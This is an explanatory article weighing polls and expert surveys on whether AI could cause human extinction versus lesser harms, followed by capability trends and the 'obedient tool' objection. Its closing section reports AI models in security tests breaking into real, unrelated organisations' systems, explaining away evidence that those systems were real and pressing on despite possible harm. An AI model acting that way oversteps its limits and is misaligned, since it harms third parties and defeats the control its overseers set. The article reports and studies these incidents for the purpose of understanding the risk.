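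A cross-tabulation, which sorts people by their answers to two questions at once, would show how many people reject extinction but accept other harms, though not what they mean by those answers. Every pollster here already has the data to make one. YouGov's published tables break each answer down by sex, age, race, education, party, past vote, income and region, but not by the answers to other questions.

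Two results come close to answering this question. In one, Engagious (2026), a firm that tests political messages, found that people supported six AI policies whether or not they worried about catastrophic future risks. The other polls don't compare people who worry about such risks with people who don't. However, this comparison covers policies rather than harms, and worry about catastrophe rather than extinction.

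In YouGov's 2023 poll, 17 percent of Americans were not even somewhat concerned about any of the nine listed causes of extinction. They are part of the 54 percent who lacked such concern about AI, so the other 37 percent of adults were not concerned about AI ending humanity but were concerned about something else doing so, such as nuclear weapons. Most of the people who were unconcerned about AI could therefore imagine human extinction and worry about it, but from another cause. This fits the written comments, in which "other priorities" was the most common theme.

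### Why the figures differ so much

The share of Americans on the sceptical side in 2026 was 7, 22, 25 or 38 percent, depending on the poll. The results differ mostly because pollsters asked different questions.

Quinnipiac asked whether future AI systems "could potentially threaten" human survival, while YouGov asked how concerned people were that AI "will cause the end of the human race". Someone who puts the odds of extinction at one in twenty could easily say yes to the first question and not be very concerned about the second. Quinnipiac's wording also covers threats that humanity survives. Public First's phrase, "destroy humanity", falls somewhere between the two, because a reader might take it to include a ruined civilisation with people still living in it. The 17 percent who called it "almost certain" may have meant that AI almost certainly has the power to destroy humanity, or that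 it almost certainly will.

Calling extinction "likely" is a stronger claim than any of these. In Jain (2026), *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, 27 percent of registered voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, while 63 percent of adults told Public First that the risk was at least moderate.

The answer options also matter. YouGov let people say they weren't sure, and 18 percent did. In Quinnipiac's poll, only about 2 percent didn't pick a side on the survival question. Leaving out YouGov's unsure respondents raises the concerned share from 45 percent to 54 percent, which closes about a third of the gap with Quinnipiac's 73 percent. Most of the rest must come from the wording, the September news, or both.

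A poll's answer options can also affect its result. Verasight's *People worry AI could dominate humans* (2025) reports that 69 percent of 1,509 American adults polled in the summer of 2025 were somewhat, very or extremely concerned about AI dominating humans, while 25 percent were not at all concerned. A month earlier, YouGov (2025) had found only 43 percent concerned about AI ending the human race. It is natural for more people to fear domination than extinction, since people can live under domination. But Verasight also offered three levels of concern and only one option for the unconcerned. Someone who was faintly uneasy had to choose "somewhat concerned", while YouGov would have let the same person choose "not very concerned".

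#### Worry and likelihood

In April 2023 Rethink Priorities surveyed 2,444 American adults and adjusted the results to match the population. It suspected that people answering YouGov's question about concern might be reporting how probable they thought extinction was, how bad it would be, or how anxious they felt, so it asked about anxiety and probability separately.

Seventy-two percent of respondents worried only a little or not at all in their daily lives about any negative effects of AI, and fewer than 10 percent worried a lot. Expecting AI to do more harm than good predicted this worry better than expecting extinction did. Most people who tell pollsters they are concerned about the end of the human race apparently don't worry about it much from day to day.

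Belief in extinction by AI depended heavily on the time frame. Nine percent of respondents thought it at least moderately likely within 10 years, and 22 percent within 50. Only the deadline changed between those two questions, so it must explain much of the rise. In a YouGov poll the same month that set no time limit, 44 percent called extinction "somewhat" or "very" likely, though the deadline may not explain all of that difference because the answer scales also differed. The number of people counted as rejecting extinction by AI therefore depends on whether the count includes those who expect it only after the deadline.

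The results differ again when people give a probability. In 2023, Rethink Priorities asked Americans how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100. According to its later summary, the most common answer was about 1 percent, but the median was around 15 percent, which is within the range Geoffrey Hinton gives. Thirteen percent answered exactly zero.

By that measure, the average American was about as alarmed as a famous pessimist. That is hard to reconcile with the April survey, in which most people called extinction within 50 years slightly likely at most, unless many people consider 15 percent "slightly likely", which they may well do. People who rarely think about small probabilities might also just write down a number that looks small.

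The share of people who completely deny the risk varies less across these polls than any other result. Ten percent told YouGov in 2023 that it was impossible for AI to end the human race, 13 percent answered zero in the Rethink Priorities poll, and 7 percent told Public First in 2026 that there was no risk. The questions differ too much for these figures to show a decline. All three polls suggest that roughly one in ten Americans holds the strongest form of the objection, and that most people who are unconcerned about extinction hold a weaker one.

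#### One threat or nine

YouGov's April 2023 poll tested the effect of question wording. Earlier that month, the firm had asked 20,810 adults about AI ending the human race, and 46 percent were concerned. Critics said the preceding questions were loaded because respondents had already read about AI overtaking human intelligence and about an open letter that cited "profound risks to society and humanity".

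YouGov ran the poll again with 1,000 people and a different design. It dropped the question about superhuman intelligence and moved the one about the letter later. It asked first about human extinction from any cause, then about AI alongside eight other threats, and let people say that a threat was impossible before asking how concerned they were about it. The share concerned about AI was again 46 percent, so the order of the questions isn't what inflates concern.

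AI ranked fifth of the nine threats, at 46 percent. Two thirds of Americans were concerned about nuclear weapons ending humanity and as many about world war, followed by pandemics at 53 percent and climate change at 52 percent. Alien invasion came last, but 25 percent were still at least somewhat concerned about it, so "somewhat concerned" can't be a very demanding standard.

Before respondents saw the list, 43 percent said they were concerned about the human race ending from any cause. That is lower than the figure for AI alone, even though extinction caused by AI is one kind of extinction. YouGov attributed this to the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge a specific scenario more probable than the general outcome that includes it. Naming a cause makes extinction easier to picture. Respondents in the 2026 polls may have made the same error, since 41 percent were concerned about "a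 technology" ending the human race and, a month later, 45 percent were concerned about AI doing so. However, that difference is within the two polls' combined margin of error.

Far fewer people name AI as a cause of human extinction when they have to choose among possible causes. When Rethink Priorities asked for the single most likely cause, 4 percent chose AI, 8 percent chose pandemics and 42 percent chose nuclear war. In YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), people could pick up to three causes, and 16 percent included robots or AI. These results don't show that the other 96 or 84 percent of Americans reject extinction by AI, only that they think something else is more likely, which is a survey version of the "other priorities" answer.

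### Politics and age

In YouGov's polls, the share of Americans concerned about AI ending the human race was almost the same in April 2026 (45 percent) as in April 2023 (46 percent), though it was lower in March 2025 (37 percent) and June 2025 (43 percent). The views of the two political camps have diverged over that period.

In 2023, conservatives were slightly more concerned than liberals about AI ending humanity, by 45 percent to 42. By 2026, 61 percent of liberals were concerned, compared with 44 percent of conservatives, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. The 3-point gap in 2023 could have been chance, but the 17-point gap in 2026 almost certainly isn't. Conservatives barely moved, so the change that needs explaining is the rise in concern among liberals.

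A first round of tests by Engagious suggests one possible answer. Engagious told participants that they should worry about catastrophic risks because Musk, Altman and Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned of them. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not. If the warnings of the past three years had the same effect outside the test, they would have produced roughly the trend YouGov found. President Trump has also dismissed warnings about existential risk, as The Express Tribune notes, which may have kept conservatives' views from changing. Both explanations are guesses, because nobody has followed the same people over time to see what changed their minds.

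Opinion seems to differ less by party than by ideology. In YouGov's April 2026 survey, 52 percent of Democrats and 48 percent of Republicans were concerned about AI ending the human race. Nearly equal shares were unconcerned (36 and 35 percent), because more Republicans were unsure. In September, Public First asked a different question and found a somewhat wider gap, with 70 percent of people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 and 60 percent of Trump voters seeing at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity.

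Both parties include people who are unconcerned about extinction but concerned about another harm from AI. In the April survey, 81 percent of Democrats and 79 percent of Republicans were concerned about AI replacing jobs. Given the shares unconcerned about extinction, at least 17 percent of Democrats and 14 percent of Republicans were concerned about jobs but not extinction. Only two or three hundred people from each party answered the question about jobs, so this three-point gap is too small to show a difference between the parties.

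An October 2025 study of 16 worries about AI, which Travis M. wrote up for Clearer Thinking, found that political alignment had no statistically significant effect on people's overall concern. All the demographic factors together explained only 8 percent of the variation. This could fit YouGov's trend if the liberal shift is mostly recent, or if it is specific to extinction and disappears when averaged with the 15 other worries. The second possibility would mean that liberals and conservatives disagree more about whether AI could end humanity than about whether it is dangerous.

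Polls that make people choose from a list give the opposite political result, with Republicans more likely than Democrats to name AI as a cause of extinction. In YouGov's 2025 poll, which let people pick up to three most likely causes, 18 percent of Republicans and 12 percent of Democrats picked AI. But 56 percent of Democrats used a pick on climate change, compared with 12 percent of Republicans, so Republicans had more picks left for other causes, and the result doesn't show that they worry more about AI. Rethink Priorities found the same pattern in 2023, when an estimated 6 percent of Republicans and 3 percent of Democrats named AI as the single most likely cause.

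Concern used to depend far more on age than on politics. In YouGov's redesigned 2023 poll, 60 percent of adults under 30 were concerned about AI ending humanity, twice the share among people aged 65 and over. Three years later, older people had become more worried and younger people less, leaving 43 percent of the youngest group and 44 percent of the oldest concerned. The samples for each age group are small, a few hundred people at most, but a 30-point gap is too large to have disappeared by chance. Perhaps young people have grown used to AI, while older people have heard more about it. The 2023 poll gives some reason to doubt that growing used to AI reduces concern, since 63 percent of people who often used AI tools were concerned, compared with 37 percent of those who never did.

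### Britain and the Netherlands

There is less evidence from outside the United States, and most of it measures whether AI comes to mind as a cause of extinction, not whether people reject the idea. In the summer of 2024, Rethink Priorities asked 1,452 adults in Great Britain to list, in their own words, the three things most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years. It categorized the answers with an AI model, checked them by hand and weighted the results to match the population. An estimated 9 percent of British adults would name AI. Climate change came first at 58 percent, followed by nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction at 42 percent, pandemics at 37 percent and cosmic events such as asteroids at 25 percent.

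In 2023 YouGov gave the British public a ready-made list, and 17 percent picked AI. A smaller share named AI when people wrote their own answers, and the difference is larger than it looks. People who wrote their own answers nearly always gave three, while those who chose from YouGov's list seem to have picked about two, so the open question should have produced higher figures for every answer. It did for climate change, which 58 percent named in the open question and 38 percent picked from the list.

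Rethink Priorities offered two explanations. People may not think of AI on their own but find it plausible once somebody mentions it. Or they may think of it but leave it out for fear of looking silly, until seeing it on a pollster's list makes it feel acceptable to choose. If the first explanation is right, many people have no settled view on whether AI will end humanity, and their poll answers are immediate reactions to the idea. If the second is right, the fear is more common than people admit, and some who publicly make the "not extinction" objection may privately have that fear.

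The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch organisation, had asked people in the United States and the Netherlands a similar open question about extinction by 2100. About 7 percent of the Americans and 11 percent of the Dutch mentioned AI. In the United States, as in Britain, listing AI as an option roughly doubles the number of people who name it.

The American pattern also appears in British politics. Voters for Reform UK, a right-wing party whose manifesto raised no concerns about AI, tended to be the most likely to name it. They were also much less likely than others to name climate change, and Rethink Priorities thought they might have named AI simply to fill the space this left.

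These surveys can't be used to estimate how many people in Britain or the Netherlands reject the claim that AI could cause human extinction but accept that it could cause other harms. Someone who leaves AI off a list of the three most likely causes of extinction may think AI couldn't cause it, or may think AI is the fourth most likely cause.

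## Do AI researchers draw the same line?

Most Americans who are unconcerned about extinction still worry about some other harm from AI. AI researchers know the technology better, and three surveys of them are compatible, though they seem to conflict because they asked about different things. In one, 3.4 percent named existential risk as their greatest worry about AI. In another, half put the chance of extinction or a comparable disaster at 5 percent or more. In the third, 43 percent agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated, yet 77 percent thought technical researchers should be concerned about them.

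### One worry per researcher

In the summer of 2024, a team at University College London emailed 99,516 people who had recently written papers on AI. One of its questions was "What one thing most worries you about AI?" O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, sorted the 3,718 answers into 51 categories. An answer could fall into as many as three, so the shares add up to about 137 percent. These are some of them:

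| Greatest worry | Share of answers | Number (approx.) |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% | 394 |
| Misuse | 9.9% | 368 |
| Misinformation | 8.8% | 327 |
| Jobs | 7.1% | 264 |
| Hype | 5.1% | 190 |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% | 149 |
| Existential risk | 3.4% | 126 |
| Advanced AI | 2.0% | 74 |
| Nothing | 1.4% | 52 |
| Disempowerment | 1.0% | 37 |

The "existential risk" category is broader than extinction, since it covers any fear that advanced AI could do catastrophic or irreversible harm. Four other categories are similar: alignment and control (whether AI will do what people want), advanced AI, disempowerment, and unspecified fears about safety (1.6 percent). Together, the five categories cover at most 12 percent of the answers.

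O'Donovan and colleagues call the 3 percent figure a corrective to the AI safety field's focus on long-term, speculative risks. The figure shows that few researchers put existential risk first, but not how many think AI could cause extinction, because each person could name only one greatest worry. Only 0.9 percent named fraud and 1.2 percent security, yet when the same researchers ticked harms on a list, cybercrime was in the top three, along with disinformation and the use of data without consent.

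Most people named a worry without mentioning the ones they reject, but a few gave more detail. One researcher, whose answer was counted under malicious use, was "not worried about super intelligent gone-rogue AI itself" but about armed forces, criminals and profit-hungry corporations using much stupider systems. That is close to the "not extinction" objection, although a corporation or an army could also cause extinction.

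The paper also concludes that researchers tend to see AI as a "normal technology" rather than a potential superintelligence. But 51 percent of those surveyed agreed that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is inevitable, and only 24 percent disagreed. The survey didn't define AGI, which usually means AI that can match humans across most mental tasks. Those who thought it inevitable were more likely to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry (5 percent versus 1 percent). Still, about 95 percent of them named something else, so putting another worry first doesn't show that someone expects AI to stay weak.

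Few of these researchers seem to deny AI risk in general. Only 1.4 percent answered that nothing worried them, one of them because AI is "just a software". The share who deny it may be higher, since 542 of the 4,260 people in the final sample left the question blank, and some of those who complained about hype may think all the dangers are exaggerated. But researchers can be optimistic about AI without thinking it safe. In the same survey, 87 percent said that AI's benefits outweigh or balance its risks, compared with 57 percent of the British public in an earlier poll. O'Donovan and colleagues also cite a study of 2,352 AI scientists by Bao and others, in which the largest group, 41 percent, saw both high risks and high benefits.

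### What the 5 percent includes

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, asked researchers for probabilities. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the answers of 2,778 people who had published at six leading AI venues, collected in October 2023. Nearly everyone estimated how good or bad "high-level machine intelligence" would be for humanity in the long run if somebody builds it. The term means machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Each person also answered one of three more specific questions, assigned at random.

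| What the question asked about | People | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-level machine intelligence having an "extremely bad" effect, such as human extinction | 2,704 | 9% | 5% |
| Future AI advances causing extinction or similar disempowerment | 1,321 | 16.2% | 5% |
| The same, within the next 100 years | 655 | 14.4% | 5% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causing extinction or similar disempowerment | 661 | 19.4% | 10% |

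The last three questions asked about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", so the survey didn't support the headlines that said researchers saw a 5 percent chance that AI could wipe out humanity. A researcher who is certain that AI will never kill everyone, but sees a 5 percent chance that machines will permanently take control, would correctly answer 5 percent. So would a researcher who sees a 5 percent chance that everyone will die. Only the first researcher makes the "not extinction" objection, but the survey records the same answer for both.

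Extinction can't be more probable than "extinction or disempowerment", so at least half of the researchers who answered the main version must put extinction at 5 percent or less. The joint figure sets no minimum for extinction, though, because all of them could have been thinking only of disempowerment.

Katja Grace, who leads the survey, explains in AI Impacts' October 2025 *FAQ* that the team chose the broad wording because it cared about any outcome that would effectively end humanity, not only the death of every person. She acknowledges that literal extinction may make up a low fraction of the total. Her evidence is that some respondents mentioned other outcomes in their written comments and that, anecdotally, AI researchers often say they are more concerned about other things. This evidence is thin, but it suggests that many researchers who sound alarmed in the headlines would reject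 the extinction claim if asked about it separately.

Others have since reused the question's wording. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 AI models the same question, so its results also combine extinction with disempowerment. It compared the models' answers with those of the 1,321 researchers.

Two details in the table are relevant to the public's objections. The median stayed at 5 percent when the question added a limit of 100 years, so researchers who take the risk seriously mostly don't seem to place it in the very distant future. Researchers also gave higher estimates when the question was about losing control than when it was about AI advances in general, although loss of control is only one way AI advances could lead to disaster. Like the public in YouGov's 2023 poll, they seem to have committed the conjunction fallacy.

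The survey also allows the kind of calculation that worked for the public. On the first question, 57.8 percent gave extremely bad outcomes a chance of at least 5 percent, so 42.2 percent gave them less. Separately, 86 percent of the researchers who rated a list of 11 AI scenarios thought the spread of false information deserved "substantial" or "extreme" concern. If the random subset who rated the scenarios resembles the rest, at least 28 percent of researchers held both views:

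42.2 + 86 − 100 = 28.2

That is two thirds of those who gave extremely bad outcomes less than a 5 percent chance, almost the same proportion as among Americans who were unconcerned about human survival in the Quinnipiac poll. The match is partly luck, since a researcher who answers 4 percent is hardly denying the risk. At most 14 percent of researchers could be general deniers, because no more than that thought false information deserved less than substantial concern. Many of those presumably worried about something else on the list, such as dangerous groups making engineered viruses or rulers using AI to control their populations (73 percent each).

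### The dispute over the survey

Several AI researchers object to how AI Impacts asked its questions. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part after reading them. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he said that many of the questions came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective" and that some required respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist. Tim van Erven, of the University of Amsterdam, took part and regretted it. He called the extinction questions "baseless speculation" because they didn't specify how AI would kill everyone.

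The results answer part of this criticism. Only the first question in the table assumes high-level machine intelligence, and the others produced medians at least as high. The question that named loss of control as the mechanism produced the highest. AI Impacts also points out that half of the respondents were asked about misinformation, inequality and other everyday risks before the survey mentioned extinction. Dietterich also doubts that people filling in a survey carry out a careful risk analysis. That broader complaint is harder to answer, because respondents weren't asked to justify their numbers.

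The funding has also drawn criticism. Open Philanthropy paid for the 2023 survey, and AI Impacts has received money from other backers of effective altruism, a movement that aims to do the most good with limited resources and has increasingly treated AI as an existential threat. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communications researcher, told Scientific American that people in AI are growing less willing to let effective altruists set the field's agenda. Grace replies that money for such work has been easy to find, so her team had little reason to please anyone, and that it spent much of the money paying respondents $50 each to reduce bias. This makes deliberate distortion unlikely, but people who already think extinction is an important topic may still write more questions about it.

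The government funder UK Research and Innovation paid for the London team's survey through a programme on responsible AI, according to UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025). O'Donovan and colleagues urge policymakers to work on risks that already concern the public "rather than speculating on future potential risks". They criticise AI Impacts for treating researchers as forecasters with privileged knowledge, which they think hides how uncertain and divided the field is. Grace agrees that the forecasts are unreliable but argues that they are still useful, because people have often assumed that nobody who works in AI worries about existential risk, and even rough guesses show that this is false.

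#### Who answered

AI Impacts heard back from 15 percent of the people it contacted. O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6 percent, but that counts everyone who started their survey. The 4,260 people in their analysis make up 4.3 percent of those invited. With rates this low, either result could be badly wrong if people with certain opinions were much more likely to reply.

AI Impacts did more to prevent this. Its invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and 95 percent of the people who answered any question reached the end. But Grace estimates that about 15 percent of those who looked at the survey left without answering anything, as Dietterich did. If all of them had put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at zero, the share giving at least 5 percent would drop from 57.8 to about 49 percent, and the median would be just below 5 percent. Even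 this extreme assumption hardly changes the result, but it covers only people who opened the survey, and most of those invited never did.

Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, objected that AI Impacts left out the main conferences on AI and ethics. She also suspected that busy senior researchers like her ignore survey invitations. The London survey drew on a wider group that included social scientists who study AI, which might explain some of the difference in tone between the two surveys.

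Grace's best evidence against the charge that worried people inflated the figures comes from respondents who had thought only "a little" or "very little" about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines. Their median was 5 percent, the same as for the whole sample, so the headline result remains even without the people who had thought about it a lot, whose median was 9 percent. But if researchers who have given the subject little thought produce the same figure as the whole sample, that figure may reflect a general sense that the risk is small but real, and little expertise. In one earlier study, college graduates gave estimates of extinction risk nearly a million times lower after seeing examples of rare events, such as being killed by lightning. Grace doubts that AI researchers would do the same, since someone who means one in a million would more naturally write 0 or 1 percent than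 5.

### "Overstated", but worth worrying about

The third survey, reported in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked respondents to rate their agreement with nine statements on a five-point scale instead of estimating probabilities. Severin Field emailed 1,090 people with experience in machine learning, most of them authors of conference papers, and 111 took part. Forty-three percent agreed that "catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated", and 77 percent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about such risks.

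Those shares add up to 120 percent, so at least 20 percent of the experts agreed with both statements. That is nearly half of those who thought the risks overstated, and the overlap could be as high as 43 percent of all the experts. The two views are compatible, since a person can think a danger is exaggerated and still want precautions against it.

The much larger AI Impacts survey shows a similar pattern. About 55 percent of researchers said that people's concerns about future AI risks come "to a large extent" or "almost entirely" from misunderstanding AI research. Seventy percent wanted society to prioritize AI safety research more than it does now. Different random subsets answered the two questions, but if the subsets are similar, at least a quarter of researchers hold both views. Grace and colleagues also found a version of "other priorities" among these specialists. Most respondents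 considered the King Midas problem, in which an AI follows its goal too literally, to be important, but they did not generally think it was more valuable to work on today than other problems in AI.

Neither survey shows where these people stand on extinction. Field's statements mention catastrophe, not extinction, and somebody who calls the risks "overstated" may be comparing them with a forecast of certain doom. Some experts were clearer when he asked an open question about the biggest misconception in the debate. One wrote that the pressing risk was "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways", not evil AI destroying humanity. Another thought people wrongly attributed catastrophic risk to rogue AI when it came from slow damage to society, such as fake news, inequality and more frequent wars. Like some of the Americans who wrote to Rethink Priorities, these experts reject one account of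 the danger from AI but worry about another.

#### Tools and agents

Field looked at which opinions tended to go together and found two clusters. In the first, which he calls "AI as controllable tool", people believe that future AIs will have no goals of their own, that humans can always turn them off, and that catastrophic risks are overstated. They also tend to want AGI sooner. In the second, "AI as uncontrollable agent", people expect advanced AIs to develop a drive to preserve themselves and think researchers should be concerned about catastrophe.

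The clusters describe opinions better than they describe people. "Overstated" belongs to the tool cluster and "should be concerned" to the agent cluster, but at least a fifth of the experts agreed with both. The links between opinions can also be weak, because Field counted any correlation of at least .25, and at that level one answer accounts for only about 6 percent of the variation in another.

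He also asked how well the experts knew some ideas from AI safety research. Sixty-three percent had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. It is the theory that intelligent agents will pursue some of the same intermediate goals, such as staying switched on, whatever their final goal is. Fifty-eight percent knew as little about "scalable oversight", meaning ways to supervise AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. Experts who knew these ideas were less likely to hold the tool view. Among those familiar with scalable oversight, 15 percent agreed that people can always just turn AIs off, compared with 41 percent of the others.

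Field's data can't establish whether scepticism comes more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with its premises, as he suggests it may, though this could be true of some people. Worried people have more reason to read about AI safety, so concern could lead to familiarity instead. The sample also included safety researchers, who naturally know the terms and are worried, and they could account for part of the link. The link is also weak, since familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −.23 with calling catastrophic risks overstated, which explains about 5 percent of the variation. The 15 percent who were familiar with scalable oversight but trusted the off switch were about four people.

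If ignorance of the arguments were the main cause of scepticism, reading them should change some minds. Field tested this by randomly giving each participant one of four short texts:

- an essay by Stuart Russell on why machines might pursue the wrong goals
- Bill Joy's older warning about dangerous technologies, which deals mostly with technologies other than AI
- part of Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, a dramatic account of rapid AI progress in the near future
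- a WIRED article about preventing the malicious use of AI, which mentions neither AGI nor existential risk and served as a baseline

Participants rated the nine statements before and after reading. Concern rose slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance, and the alarming texts had about the same effect as the WIRED article. Readers found Russell's essay the most convincing. Some objected to the reasoning, and one complained that the writer would "extrapolate naively" from a set of data points.

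Field thinks the lack of change supports his idea of two robust worldviews. A simpler explanation is that the experiment was too small and too brief. Only 87 people reached the final part of the survey, or about 22 for each text, so the experiment could have missed all but a large shift. Reading an excerpt for less than five minutes is also a poor substitute for knowing a subject. The result is evidence against the idea that one short article will change an expert's mind, but it doesn't show whether more reading would.

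The comparisons between professions are weaker still. Safety researchers rated "overstated" 1.57 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry. But every average published for the safety group is a multiple of one-seventh, which suggests the group had seven members. Most of them came through the Cambridge fellowship where Field did the study. About 90 percent of the people he emailed didn't reply, and he acknowledges that those already interested in AI safety may have been more likely to reply. If they were, the 77 percent and the familiarity figures are probably too high for the field as a whole.

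### Newer surveys by size of harm

No expert survey from 2025 or 2026 appears to report the probability of extinction separately from other outcomes. AI Impacts ran its survey again in 2024 but still described the results as "coming soon" more than a year later. Since it asks nearly the same questions each time, the new figures will probably still combine extinction with disempowerment.

Two newer studies do distinguish between harms of different sizes. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts in late 2025 about 24 kinds of AI risk. The survey ran over several rounds, and the experts could see one another's reasoning and revise their answers. They gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if governments and companies take no additional measures. They put the chance at 21.5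 percent for AI with dangerous capabilities and 21 percent for weapons and cyberattacks.

These numbers sound much more alarming than a 5 percent chance of extinction or disempowerment, but the highest level of harm on the scale, "catastrophic", was far less severe than extinction. It could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to something intangible, such as democracy. Hurricane Katrina did over $100 billion of damage. An expert who thinks extinction is impossible could therefore give all 24 risks a high score without contradiction. When Saeri and colleagues asked experts for their three main concerns, no more than 27 percent chose any one risk, so their priorities were about as scattered as those of the researchers in the London survey.

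In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel about two sizes of disaster. According to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, its experts include industry leaders, policy researchers and economists as well as AI scientists, so their answers aren't those of AI researchers alone. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the median expert saw a 62 percent chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, compared with 35 percent for the median member of the public.

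The experts' figures were far lower for a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. They gave AI a 1 percent chance of causing one by 2050 if the technology progresses slowly, and 5 percent if it progresses rapidly. The figures for 2100 were 2 and 10 percent. Some forecasters expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules before deaths could reach that level. The experts distinguish "AI will do serious harm" from "AI will kill a large part of humanity." But even the larger disaster could leave more than seven billion people alive, and the institute's summary gives no forecast for extinction.

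An older forecasting tournament did ask about extinction directly, and Saeri and colleagues give its estimate as roughly 3 percent this century. A follow-up project brought together forecasters who were sceptical about AI risk and forecasters who were concerned. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that they remained about 20 percentage points apart on the chance of an existential catastrophe. They were much closer on a broader question, whether AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years. The median was 40 percent among the concerned and 30 percent among the sceptics. Because the question covers such a long period, a sceptic could give that answer and still expect little trouble this century.

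## Will AI stay too weak or too obedient to be dangerous?

Some people expect no catastrophe from AI because they see it as a tool that people control. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field's survey of 111 experts, 42 percent agreed that AGI is too far away to worry about. Thirty-seven percent agreed that future AIs will be tools without goals or drives of their own, and 35 percent agreed that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly. These beliefs, like the similar reasons people gave Rethink Priorities, would rule out an AI takeover if true, but they would not rule out fraud, surveillance or unemployment.

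### "Not yet"

Hardly anyone thinks today's AI could defeat humanity. Whether that is a reason not to worry depends on how soon AI might become able to do so and how much warning people would get.

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, tracks their progress with a measure called the time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines this as the length of task an AI can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task would take a human expert. A model with a 50 percent horizon of one hour should complete about half of the tasks that take an expert an hour, though the model itself might need only minutes.

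The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The paper estimates that horizons double about every 3.6 months. At that pace, 27 hours would become 270 in a year, or nearly seven working weeks.

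Part of the earlier growth in AI time horizons was easier to achieve than it looked. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 therefore took much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. But the best models had passed that range by March 2025, so this doesn't explain the gains since then.

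A more serious doubt is that success on tasks a computer can check may not carry over to work that needs judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But models are improving at this kind of work. METR rated newer ones, such as Claude Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, while it rated models from a year earlier "clearly below the bar".

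The best current evidence that AI is still too weak to be dangerous comes from inside the AI companies. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts with data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. Estimates extrapolated from METR's measure put the length of tasks that AI completes 80 percent of the time at 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Even a 33-fold gap would close in about 18 months if the task length AI can handle doubled every 3.6 months. More importantly, Naam found that OpenAI's internal figure grew far more slowly from June to October than forecast. If that continues, it could be years before AI is capable enough to be dangerous.

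The objection still stands, but defending it now requires an argument about how quickly AI will progress in real work. Pointing to what AI can't do today is no longer enough, because the list of those things keeps getting shorter. However, none of these measurements tests whether an AI could overpower people trying to stop it, and a model could finish a month-long programming project without threatening humanity.

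### "It only does what it is told"

A sceptic can argue that software has only the purposes people give it. On this view, if it does something harmful, somebody gave it a bad instruction, which can be replaced with a better one.

One weakness of the claim that AI will stay obedient is that developers don't write a modern model's behaviour line by line. They train it on examples and rewards, then test what it does. Swoboda and colleagues point out that developers still understand little about how the resulting systems work. Whether a model behaves as intended in an untested situation is therefore partly a matter of luck.

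Events in 2026 directly tested the claim that AI will stay too weak or too obedient to be dangerous. In September, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real organisations' computer systems during security tests. In each test, the model had to retrieve a hidden piece of information from a fictional target. The model was told it had no internet access, but a setup mistake gave it access, and it attacked organisations that had nothing to do with the test.

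A sceptic can read the incidents as support, because people made a mistake and the models did what they were told. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) observes that the models seemed to stay focused on their assigned tests rather than pursue independent goals. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, writes that the cause "was not a model deciding to break out". The instructions also did not say which systems were off limits.

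Anthropic took much the same view in July, when it called the first three incidents closer to operational failures. It changed its mind after a longer investigation, which found that the models had tended to explain away evidence that the systems were real and had kept pursuing the task even when this could do harm. Anthropic calls these faults biased reasoning and recklessness.

In the worst case, the model Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation. Researchers edited the evidence in the original record to make it clearer that the systems were real, then restarted the model from points in that record. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly carried on, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, recognised that its target was a real company and attacked it anyway, assuming the company was part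 of the exercise. When researchers added hints that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead much less often.

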